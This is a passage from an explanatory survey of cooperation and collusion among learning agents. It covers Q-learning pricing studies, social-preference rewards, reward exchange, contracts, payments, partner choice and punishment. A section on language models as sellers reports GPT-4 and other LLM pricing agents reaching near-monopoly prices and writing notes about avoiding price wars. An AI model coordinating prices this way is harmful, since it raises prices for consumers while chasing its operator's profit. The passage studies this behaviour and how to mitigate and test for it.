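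This does not answer the audit's objection, because Frick used the one-period test, which 92% of the audited pairs had passed. A cut can also be unprofitable because prices are already low. After only 10,000 periods, when Frick's agents were still charging close to the competitive price, 41% of cuts were unprofitable. Frick also tried repeating the same cut for five periods, which is harder to deter, but the agent still could not adapt its price to the rival's response. When cuts were profitable, they typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

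| Study | Deviation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Calvano and colleagues** | One cut, then the learned policy | Unprofitable in over 95% of cases |
| **Lopes de Moraes and De Losso** | One cut, then the learned policy | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| **Lopes de Moraes and De Losso** | The best plan of any length | Average gain of 17.5% |
| **Frick** | One cut, then the learned policy | Unprofitable in 36% of tests |
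| **Frick** | The same cut for five periods | 83% of the cuts that had not paid still did not pay |

Researchers also disagree about what should count as punishment. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) count a response as punishment if it is stronger than ordinary profit-maximising would produce and makes the tested deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produced it. By this standard, Q-learners punish. They answered a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched less than half of the rival's cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also require the response to make the best deviation unprofitable.

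### High prices without threats

If retaliation does not keep prices high, correlations between the agents' estimation errors may. The economists Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied this in Q-learners without memory and called it spontaneous coupling. The agents tend to change their prices at about the same time, so each observes the profit from a high price mostly when its rival's price is also high, and the profit from a low price mostly when its rival's price is also low. With the payoffs of the running example, each agent therefore compares 3 with 1 and prefers the high price. The correct comparisons hold the rival's price fixed. They are 3 with 4 and 0 with 1, and both favour the low price. The pseudo-equilibrium that Geng and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma works in a similar way.

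In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) note that this coupling requires slow learning and can disappear if the learning rates are set differently. The coupling also cannot fully explain the results of Calvano and colleagues, whose agents without memory stayed close to the competitive profit.

Agents may also stop exploring before they find a profitable deviation, the explanation Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favour. As exploration fades, a pair of agents visits only a few states. Their estimates may be correct for the prices they see, but the rest of the table keeps values based on little or no experience. If so, giving agents more prices to try with the same amount of training should make coordination harder. The average price index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

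Tran and Yu found a clearer case in a simulated financial market, where traders can raise their joint profit by trading less. Q-learners traded much less than they would in the competitive equilibrium. Yet when the researchers forced one agent to trade more, its rival did not react, and trading more was profitable. Agents that considered only the current period traded even less, though no threat of later punishment could deter them. The agents traded little because random price movements had made large trades look bad, and they had stopped trying them. This bias disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken. Too little exploration does not fully explain the results of the pricing experiment, however, where Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest when agents explored a great deal.

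High prices can also come from a mistaken model of demand. Baek and colleagues studied sellers that estimate how their own price affects their sales but leave out their rivals' prices. Suppose a seller's sales are

12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 4, and the price that maximises the two sellers' joint profit is 6. If the two prices have been equal and moving together, the seller's data look like 12 − (own price). Raising its price seems to lose half as many sales as it really would, so the seller calculates that its best price is 6. The sellers reach the monopoly price even though neither takes the other into account.

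Baek and colleagues proved that this can happen even if the sellers start with independent random prices. If these early prices are similar and all on the same side of the competitive price, the sellers revise them in the same direction, which creates the correlation. Simulations based on the Boston-area rental housing market gave similar results.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show why such prices may not last. If sellers that ignore their rivals keep experimenting enough, prices converge to the competitive level. If they experiment less, prices can settle at many levels, from nearly competitive to nearly monopolistic. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model also earns more than one that does not, so a self-interested firm has reason to stop ignoring its rivals, the mistake that keeps prices high.

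### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, in which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. In Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing software too, while a station that adopted it alone saw no significant change. If the software had only estimated demand better, a station adopting it alone should have gained as well, so the increase seems to depend on how the programs interact.

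The increase took a couple of years. These stations changed prices about once an hour. At that rate, the 850,000 periods in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would take 97 years, and Frick's 50,000 would take almost six. If the stations' software learned to raise prices by itself, it probably did not learn by the slow trial and error of Q-learning. The margins also do not show how a station would have responded to a price cut, so they could result from retaliation, coupled errors or mistaken models of demand.

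### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 periods in the market Calvano and colleagues had used. Each period, an agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

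Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and said that a firm usually sells more units when it undercuts a competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first version also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected behaviour, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

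In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the version about profitability and 29% with the other. A warning in the instructions lowered prices somewhat. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a competitor that entered the market at random lowered them further.

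An agent that writes about price wars might not start one if its rival undercuts it. Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to follow their rival's last price, which is consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu got the same correlation from a language model told to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish. When they forced price cuts, only one of nine untrained pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished them. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models charged high prices because their prices were anchored to particular numbers. Quoting all amounts in a currency unit worth a tenth as much should not affect the price index, but it did in six of seven tests.

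### The same prices from different strategies

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, into two kinds of agent that charge the same prices for different reasons. One kind trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

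The difference appeared when the researchers forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10%. Agents that had trained against the copying rival did not respond, so the cut was profitable. They had learned to avoid provoking retaliation, but not to retaliate themselves. Agents that had trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, which made it unprofitable. However, this enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

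A cooperative outcome therefore does not show that the agents are using a cooperative strategy. This applies outside markets too. Two agents that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may both be using grim trigger or both be cooperating unconditionally, and their play would be identical until one defected. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to force a defection or bring in a new partner.

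Competition authorities can run such tests on software. Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with human managers. The results could also guide the choice of remedy. If high prices depend on a convention that only one pair of programs shares, a new competitor or a change of software could break it, at least until the programs learn to coordinate again. If each program punishes any rival that undercuts it, a new competitor that charged less would also be punished.

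## Agents that give weight to the rewards of others

Most of the agents described so far cooperated, or colluded, because doing so eventually raised their own payoff. A designer can instead include other players' payoffs in an agent's reward, most simply by adding a fixed fraction w of the co-player's payoff. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 3, so it changes this agent's reward by 3w − 1. If w is above 1/3, the agent does best to cooperate whatever the co-player does. It therefore cooperates even in a single round, without memory, patience or a threat of retaliation.

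Researchers have mostly used more elaborate rewards, borrowed from economics and psychology.

### Guilt and envy

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. In a group of N players, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players j. The α term lowers utility when others earn more than player i, and the β term lowers it when they earn less. Researchers call the two terms envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is usually larger than β, though the evidence is mixed.

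With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the running example becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −4 | 1, 1 |

Here guilt removes the gain from defecting on a cooperator, as it does for any β above 1/4. But defecting is still the better reply to a defector, so the game is a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Envy makes that equilibrium harder to leave. With guilt alone, a player does better to cooperate if the co-player cooperates with probability above 1/2. Adding envy raises this threshold to 5/6, because it makes being exploited worse. Envy can help cooperation only indirectly, by giving players a reason to punish defectors.

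Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to Markov games in 2018. Players in these games collect rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Each agent instead compares running totals that fade over time:

e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old rewards fade. The penalty applies at every step while a gap lasts, so even a small β can matter. If the totals fade by 2.5% per step and β = 0.05, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone costs it about 2 in all before discounting, twice what the apple is worth.

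The experiments used groups of five actor-critic learners in Clean Up and Harvest, where a player can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another player 50. Self-interested learners did badly in both games. In Clean Up, groups of five agents with guilt earned a high total reward, and two agents consistently cleaned the river. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy helped a lot. A single envious agent among five was enough, because it fined agents that took too many apples, but the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

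Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what cooperation requires in each game. Cleaning the river gives others more apples, so an agent with guilt soon learns that cleaning reduces the penalty. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone, and how this affects the gap between players depends on where the remaining apples are. Guilt is therefore a noisy signal in Harvest, whereas a fine arrives just when an agent overharvests.

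Delaying the guilt or envy penalties eliminated their benefit. The penalties seem to work partly because they immediately follow behaviour whose damage comes much later. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier learning rather than from different goals.

Envious agents also give weight to the rewards of others, but they can act to reduce those rewards. In a small two-player game, envious agents learned to press a button that destroyed the richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. In another such game, agents with guilt gave away some of their own apples.

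### Preferences as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preference about how to divide benefits between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several types besides the purely selfish one. Competitive people want to maximise their lead over others, prosocial people want to maximise the total for everyone, and altruistic people want to maximise the benefit to others.

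McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward for learning agents. They describe any division of rewards by an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

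U = own reward − w · |target − θ|

The angle depends only on the ratio of the agents' rewards, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma both give 45°. An agent with a 45° target therefore has no extra reason to cooperate with a defector. For an agent with a 90° target, cooperating moves the angle 45° closer to the target whatever the co-player does, so cooperation becomes dominant if w is large enough.

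McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode of Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In 12 populations per game, all agents had the same target. In another 80, the targets varied around an average. The table shows average results for four kinds of population, where an equality of 1 means that all agents earn the same:

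| Targets | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target did hardly better than selfish ones, perhaps because being equally poor satisfied their target. Populations of pure altruists earned much more, but a few agents received most of the reward. Somebody still had to collect the apples, so a minority specialised in this, against their own target of rewarding others, while most agents did the work that produced the apples.

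In the mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. McKee and colleagues attribute the mixed populations' better results to this diversity. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 across all mixed populations and 15.8 across all uniform ones. In Clean Up, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2. But they did not train a uniform population with a 75° target, so the benefit could partly come from a more moderate average target. At an average of 45°, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, mixing the targets raised the totals only from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to 6 in Clean Up.

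### Altruism and fairness combined

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both concerns into one formula. If x is the agent's own return and y its co-player's, the agent maximises

(a·xᵖ + (1 − a)·yᵖ)^(1/p)

where a is the weight on its own return. With p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A lower p favours equal outcomes. For example, with a = 0.5 and p = 0.5, returns of 2 each are worth 2, while returns of 4 and 0 are worth only 1.

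The main experiment used two agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean fail. Wei and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times and counted the runs in which both, one or neither became a regular cleaner:

| What the agent maximises | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruism and fairness** | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
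| **Average of both rewards** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| **Own reward** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| **Own reward with guilt and envy** | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |

More altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made earnings and work less equal. A stronger preference for fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing it. The reward combining both also did best in Harvest, though that comparison used only one run per method.

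These agents gave their own return a weight of a = 0.3, so the co-player's return counted more than twice as much as their own. The researchers tuned a and p for each game, so a designer would have to tune them again for a new game.

Researchers can learn the weights from examples of good group outcomes instead of choosing them by hand. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) recorded 500 episodes of random play in a two-player harvesting game and removed some of the apples halfway through each one. They ranked the episodes by how well the group coped, based on how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how equal the shares were and how long agents went without food. They then fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked episodes and added it to each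 agent's reward for eating.

In tests with new kinds of disruption, agents trained on this mixture ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, much less often than agents rewarded only for eating, and they ate more overall. In a larger game with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for ordinary learners. Some of the other learned rewards made agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate little. The best version still depended partly on the researchers' judgement, because it used features they had chosen, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple.

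### How much self-interest can remain

These experiments show that some concern for others can help, but not how little would be enough. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure this using reward exchange, in which all n players commit beforehand to keep a share s of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others. After the exchange, player i has

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other players. The self-interest level s* is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation stays everyone's preferred choice, whatever the others do.

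For the running example, we need to check two cases:

1. If the co-player cooperates, cooperating earns 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting earns 4s + 0 = 4s. Cooperating is better if s < 3/4.
2. If the co-player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 4(1 − s) and defecting earns s + (1 − s) = 1. Cooperating is again better if s < 3/4.

So s* = 3/4, the point at which a player is indifferent between the two actions. This agrees with the earlier threshold for w, because at s = 3/4 the co-player's payoff counts a third as much as the player's own. If players keep only 60%, the game becomes:

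| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| **Defect** | 2.4, 1.6 | 1, 1 |

Exchange does not change the total in any cell, and two players who cooperate still earn 3 each. For the earlier versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, s* is 2/3.

A low s* means that players must give away most of their reward before they prefer to cooperate. The reason may be a strong temptation to defect, but it may also be the size of the group. Suppose that cooperating still costs 1 and produces 3, now divided among all the other players. Then

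s* = 3 / (n + 2)

which is 0.6 for three players, 0.33 for seven and 0.1 for 28. Yet at each of these thresholds, one co-player's reward counts exactly a third as much as the player's own. The share falls only because there are more co-players to pay, so values of s* are comparable only between groups of the same size. The lowest possible value is 1/n, where every player receives the group's average reward.

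Unequal transfers can be more efficient. Suppose three players are arranged in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only the next player. With equal transfers, each player must give away 40% of their rewards. If each player instead gives only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits them, 25% is enough, however large the circle is.

### Estimates for three larger games

In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated s* for Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Externality Mushrooms by training agents in stages:

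1. Train one agent alone until it knows how the game works.
2. Add players one at a time, each keeping all of its own reward, up to seven in Commons Harvest and Clean Up and five in Externality Mushrooms.
3. Lower s in steps and continue training the same agents.

Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole process five times. In Commons Harvest, the collapse described earlier, with five to seven players, happened in the second stage. The third stage was therefore a demanding test, because it began with agents that had already learned selfish habits. The estimate of s* is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total found.

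| Game | Players | Estimated s* | Weight of each co-player's reward relative to one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commons Harvest** | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | About 0.4 |
| **Clean Up** | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | About 0.5 |
| **Externality Mushrooms** | 5 | Not a dilemma | None needed |

Commons Harvest had a sharp threshold. The average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their reward and 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, the total rose more gradually, from 3,646 to 4,173 to 4,613 as the share fell from 33% to 29% to 25%. The researchers counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for 29% was 0.06. With the more common limit of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same estimate as Commons Harvest, so it is not clear that cooperation is harder to achieve in Clean Up. In Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total, because selfish players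 already do best by eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone.

The estimates also depend on where the agents start. In another test, seven agents each learned the game alone and then began training together without first becoming selfish as a group. They learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than s*, although learning took longer.

These results support the view that a modest weight on others may be enough for cooperation. Agents in Commons Harvest gave away about 70% of their reward, but each still valued its own apples about two and a half times as much as those of any one co-player. Agents also received about as much as they gave when everyone in the group earned about the same. In both dilemmas, training at s* led to higher total reward than training on the group's average reward.

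### Exploitation and idle agents

Giving weight to others' rewards works much less well if only some agents do it. Like the team agent described earlier, an agent that adds half its co-player's payoff to its own keeps cooperating with a constant defector, even though it earns nothing. Hughes and colleagues describe their agents with guilt as "quite exploitable" because these agents established cooperation in Clean Up only when they made up most of the group.

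Reward exchange gives some protection because players transfer actual rewards. With s = 0.6, a player who defects on a cooperator ends up with 2.4 instead of 4, and the cooperator gets 1.6 instead of 0. But this protects players only from others who have joined the exchange.

Too much sharing creates another difficulty, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. When everyone receives the group's average reward, an agent that does nothing receives as much as one that works hard. An agent's work does raise the average, but the effect is hard to notice among the changes caused by everyone else. Suppose the rewards that seven agents collect before sharing vary independently and by the same amount. If they share everything equally, only a seventh of the variance in an agent's final reward comes from what it collected itself. If each agent keeps 29% of what it collects, as in Commons Harvest,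 about half does. This may be why training at s* did better than full sharing.

An agent that collects nothing may still contribute. After agents in Clean Up exchanged shares of their rewards, one learned to clean full-time, and its only reward was its share of the others' apples. This division of labour makes sense if one cleaner can keep up with the pollution. In Wei and colleagues' harder version, one cleaner could not, and pairs that shared everything earned about 40% less than pairs in which both agents cleaned. However, purely selfish pairs also settled on a single cleaner, so sharing was not the only cause.

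In Commons Harvest, one agent trained alone collected more apples than seven agents did together at the best value of s. So with full sharing, all seven would have earned more if six had moved to an empty corner and left the harvesting to the seventh.

### Where the concern comes from

If the aim is to explain how self-interested agents come to cooperate, writing concern for others into the reward assumes much of the answer. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection against agents that maximise the group's total reward. It applies less strongly to agents with penalties that represent guilt and envy, because they still have to learn which behaviour reduces the penalties. An engineer who only wants a group of robots to cooperate can ignore the objection.

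Selection could produce concern for others' rewards without a designer specifying it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* with a population of 50 agents that played Clean Up and Harvest in groups of five. Each agent had a small neural network that turned all players' recent earnings into an extra reward. The agents learned from this extra reward plus the reward for the apples they collected, while an evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the weights of the more successful reward networks.

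The extra reward did not help in Clean Up and helped only moderately in Harvest when each agent had its own reward network, groups formed at random, and an agent's success depended on its own earnings. To see why, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma a share x of the population always cooperates out of concern for others, and the rest always defect. With random matching, cooperators average 3x and defectors average 1 + 3x. Cooperators earn 1 less on average, whatever the value of x, so selection removes them.

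Two changes to the set-up produced cooperation. In the first, Wang and colleagues grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In the prisoner's dilemma, if players meet their own type with probability m and a random partner otherwise, cooperators earn 3m − 1 more than defectors, so concern for others spreads if m is above 1/3. In the experiment, grouping did not improve the results of agents without a reward network.

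In the second, all five players in a group used the same reward network, and evolution selected these networks by the group's total earnings. The rest of each agent still evolved according to its own earnings. This worked as well as the hand-written guilt and envy terms, even with random groups. The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Clean Up, it was enough for agents to value other agents' earnings, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex reward with two components of opposite sign.

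Both methods still rely on the designer's assumptions. The first needs an honest signal of how cooperative each agent is, and in the second, the designer chose to select reward networks by how well the whole group does. The experiments show that selection can produce concern for others under conditions like these, but that ordinary selection on individual earnings does not readily do so.

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) assumed less about which preferences agents should have. Baker gave agents randomly chosen and uncertain preferences about one another's rewards, and the agents developed reciprocity and formed teams.

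The other reply is that self-interested agents might agree to exchange rewards. Willis and colleagues (2023) criticise adding rewards for guilt or altruism because the extra rewards have no source and a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt them. Exchanging rewards only redistributes what the players earn. In the running example, two players who would otherwise both defect can each raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by making such an agreement. They need a common currency that they value equally and some way to make the agreement binding.

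Players may still have reasons not to sign. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway can earn 4 by driving on, but only 3 under the agreement. With more than two players, a player can also gain by letting the others sign. Suppose three players are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises each other player's reward by 1.5. If nobody signs, each earns 1, and if all sign and cooperate, each earns 3. If only two sign, they can still make cooperation worthwhile between themselves and earn 1.5 each, while the third defects and earns 4. Each player would therefore prefer that only the other two sign. An agreement that takes effect only if all three sign removes this incentive, because anyone who refuses then earns 1.

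## Contracts, payments, reputation and punishment

Players who agree to share their rewards can make cooperation pay without caring about one another. Several other devices also leave each agent maximising its own reward and change something else about the game:

| Device | What it changes |
|---|---|
| **Contract** | The rewards of everyone who signs, depending on what they do |
| **Payment** | The recipient's reward, at the payer's choice and expense |
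| **Partner choice** | Who plays with whom, and how often |
| **Reputation** | What players know about a new partner's past |
| **Punishment** | The target's reward, usually at a cost to the punisher |
| **Mediator** | Who picks the moves of players that delegate |

### A contract in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players sign a contract before a single round of the running example. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator an amount t. If both make the same move, nobody pays. Each player then has two cases to consider:

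- If the co-player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4 − t.
- If the co-player defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1.

Cooperating is better in both cases if t is above 1, and at exactly 1 the player is indifferent. With t = 1.5, the game becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

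Both players have reason to sign, since each earns 3 with the contract and 1 without it. If both cooperate, neither has to pay.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) extended this idea to Markov games. Their contracts move reward between agents depending on the state and the joint action. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. They proved that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough and every agent sees the full state, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. The folk theorem, by contrast, allows both good and bad equilibria.

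The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one, and the proposer keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. In the running example, the proposer could add a signing fee of almost 2, leaving the other player with barely more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection and the proposer with nearly 5. Limiting the transfers would make the outcome fairer but might lower the total. The result fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

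Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In Clean Up, the contract set a payment for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, it set a fine for eating an apple with few other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars could pay them to stay back. The cars lose time by staying back, so no change in driving would benefit everyone without a payment.

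Ordinary reinforcement learning found good contracts in the simplest games but struggled in larger versions of Clean Up and Harvest. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. Agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, and then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In almost every version of the three more complex games, their total reward at least matched that of a central program trained to control all the agents. But the researchers had designed the form of each contract by hand, so the agents only had to choose a single number.

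### Payments without a contract

A player can also give away some of its reward without any agreement. In a single round, a self-interested player has no reason to do so, because the gift cannot affect the co-player's simultaneous move. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that such gifts do not change how players behave in the Nash equilibria of one-shot games. Gifts can still help learners find the better of two equilibria, as in Stag Hunt.

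Payments that depend on the co-player's actions are more powerful, but agents rarely learn to make them by ordinary trial and error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, explain that a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. An ordinary learner credits its actions only with rewards from the same episode. Their method, LIO, therefore gives each agent a second network that sets payments to the others, and trains it in three steps:

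1. The agents play an episode, and the payments add to the recipients' rewards.
2. The recipients update their policies.
3. The agents play again. Each payer adjusts its payments to raise its own reward in this new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

This is opponent shaping through payments instead of moves. Yang and colleagues tested it in a game called Escape Room, where one of two players must pull a lever, for a reward of −1, before the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Ordinary learners had a negative total reward. Learners with an extra "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, while pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9. In a two-player version of Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner.

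Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when only one player could pay, it defected and paid the other to cooperate. In the running example, a payment slightly above 1 would be enough, leaving the payer with nearly 3 and the recipient with slightly more than 1. The payer would take almost all of the gain over mutual defection, and the two would earn 4 in total instead of the 6 they would earn from mutual cooperation.

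A payment also has to scale with the rewards in the game. If every payoff in the running example became ten times as large, a transfer of 1.5 would no longer outweigh a temptation of 10. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) changed the scale of the rewards during training and found that agents trained with either LIO or a fixed-payment method cooperated much less in most tests.

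Their alternative, DRIVE, bases payments on differences between rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose one player in the running example keeps exploiting the other. The defector reports 4, the cooperator replies 0 − 4 = −4, and the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating is then dominant at any reward scale. DRIVE maintained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent version of Harvest, with brief dips when the rewards were close to zero.

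DRIVE depends on honest reports, which a self-interested agent may have no reason to give. In the example, a defector that reported nothing would keep its 4 for that round. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that stays silent forfeits later benefits, but they acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation and that mutual defection can return if nobody follows the protocol.

### Choosing partners

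Cooperating can also benefit an agent by attracting partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with Q-learners and the same payoffs as the running example. In each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their most recent game and chose one of them as a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse. Each pair then played the prisoner's dilemma once, knowing each other's last move.

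An agent gives up 1 by cooperating, but earns 3 from each extra game in which both players cooperate. Ignoring discounting, cooperation therefore pays if it attracts more than one such game for every three times the agent cooperates. The agents took a long time to reach that point:

1. At first they chose partners almost at random, so cooperating attracted no extra games, and they learned to defect.
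2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners who had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, they learned to defect against partners who had just defected. Exploitation became less profitable and mutual cooperation increased.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents cooperated and played something like tit-for-tat.

When the researchers matched agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. Partner choice worked partly because none of the payoffs is negative, so playing an extra game can never hurt an agent. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma where every payoff is negative or zero, being chosen often could lower an agent's total payoff.

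In this experiment, an agent's reputation was just its last move. Reputation can also support cooperation when players cannot choose their partners, though Geng and colleagues showed that partners must see it often enough. But agents may not learn to use reputation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) found that public reputations alone did not lead its agents to cooperate.

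### Who pays for punishment

Under grim trigger, a player punishes a defector by defecting, which is already the player's best reply. Other punishments lower the punisher's own payoff. Suppose a member of a five-person group gives up 3 to punish a defector, and this prevents a later defection that would have lowered each member's payoff by 1. The group gains 5 − 3 = 2, but the punisher loses 3 − 1 = 2. Each member would therefore prefer that someone else punished the defector. Game theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because members who cooperate can still free-ride on those who punish.

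One proposed solution is a metanorm, a rule that people should also punish those who fail to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) credits the term to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But enforcing a metanorm also lowers the enforcer's own payoff, so there is still an incentive to leave enforcement to others. Groups can also reward punishers directly, or give them a good reputation that attracts better partners.

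Dasgupta and Musolesi tested rewards and reputation in populations of five deep Q-learners. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), or agents outside the game could punish the players (third-party punishment). Some populations allowed both, and in half of the set-ups agents also chose their partners by reputation. Punishing cost the punisher 10 and the target 3, but an agent that punished a defector received a reward. The researchers compared two sizes of reward:

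| Reward for punishing a defector | Net result for the punisher | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | −3 | Agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed |
| **12** | +2 | Agents learned to punish defectors and to cooperate |

Cooperation failed with the smaller reward even when agents could choose their partners and gained reputation by punishing defectors, so reputation did not solve the second-order problem in this experiment. The larger reward solved it, but the simulation supplied that reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare this reward to legal systems that let enforcers take an offender's property. In a group without such a system, someone would have to provide the reward, and each member would again prefer that the others provide it.

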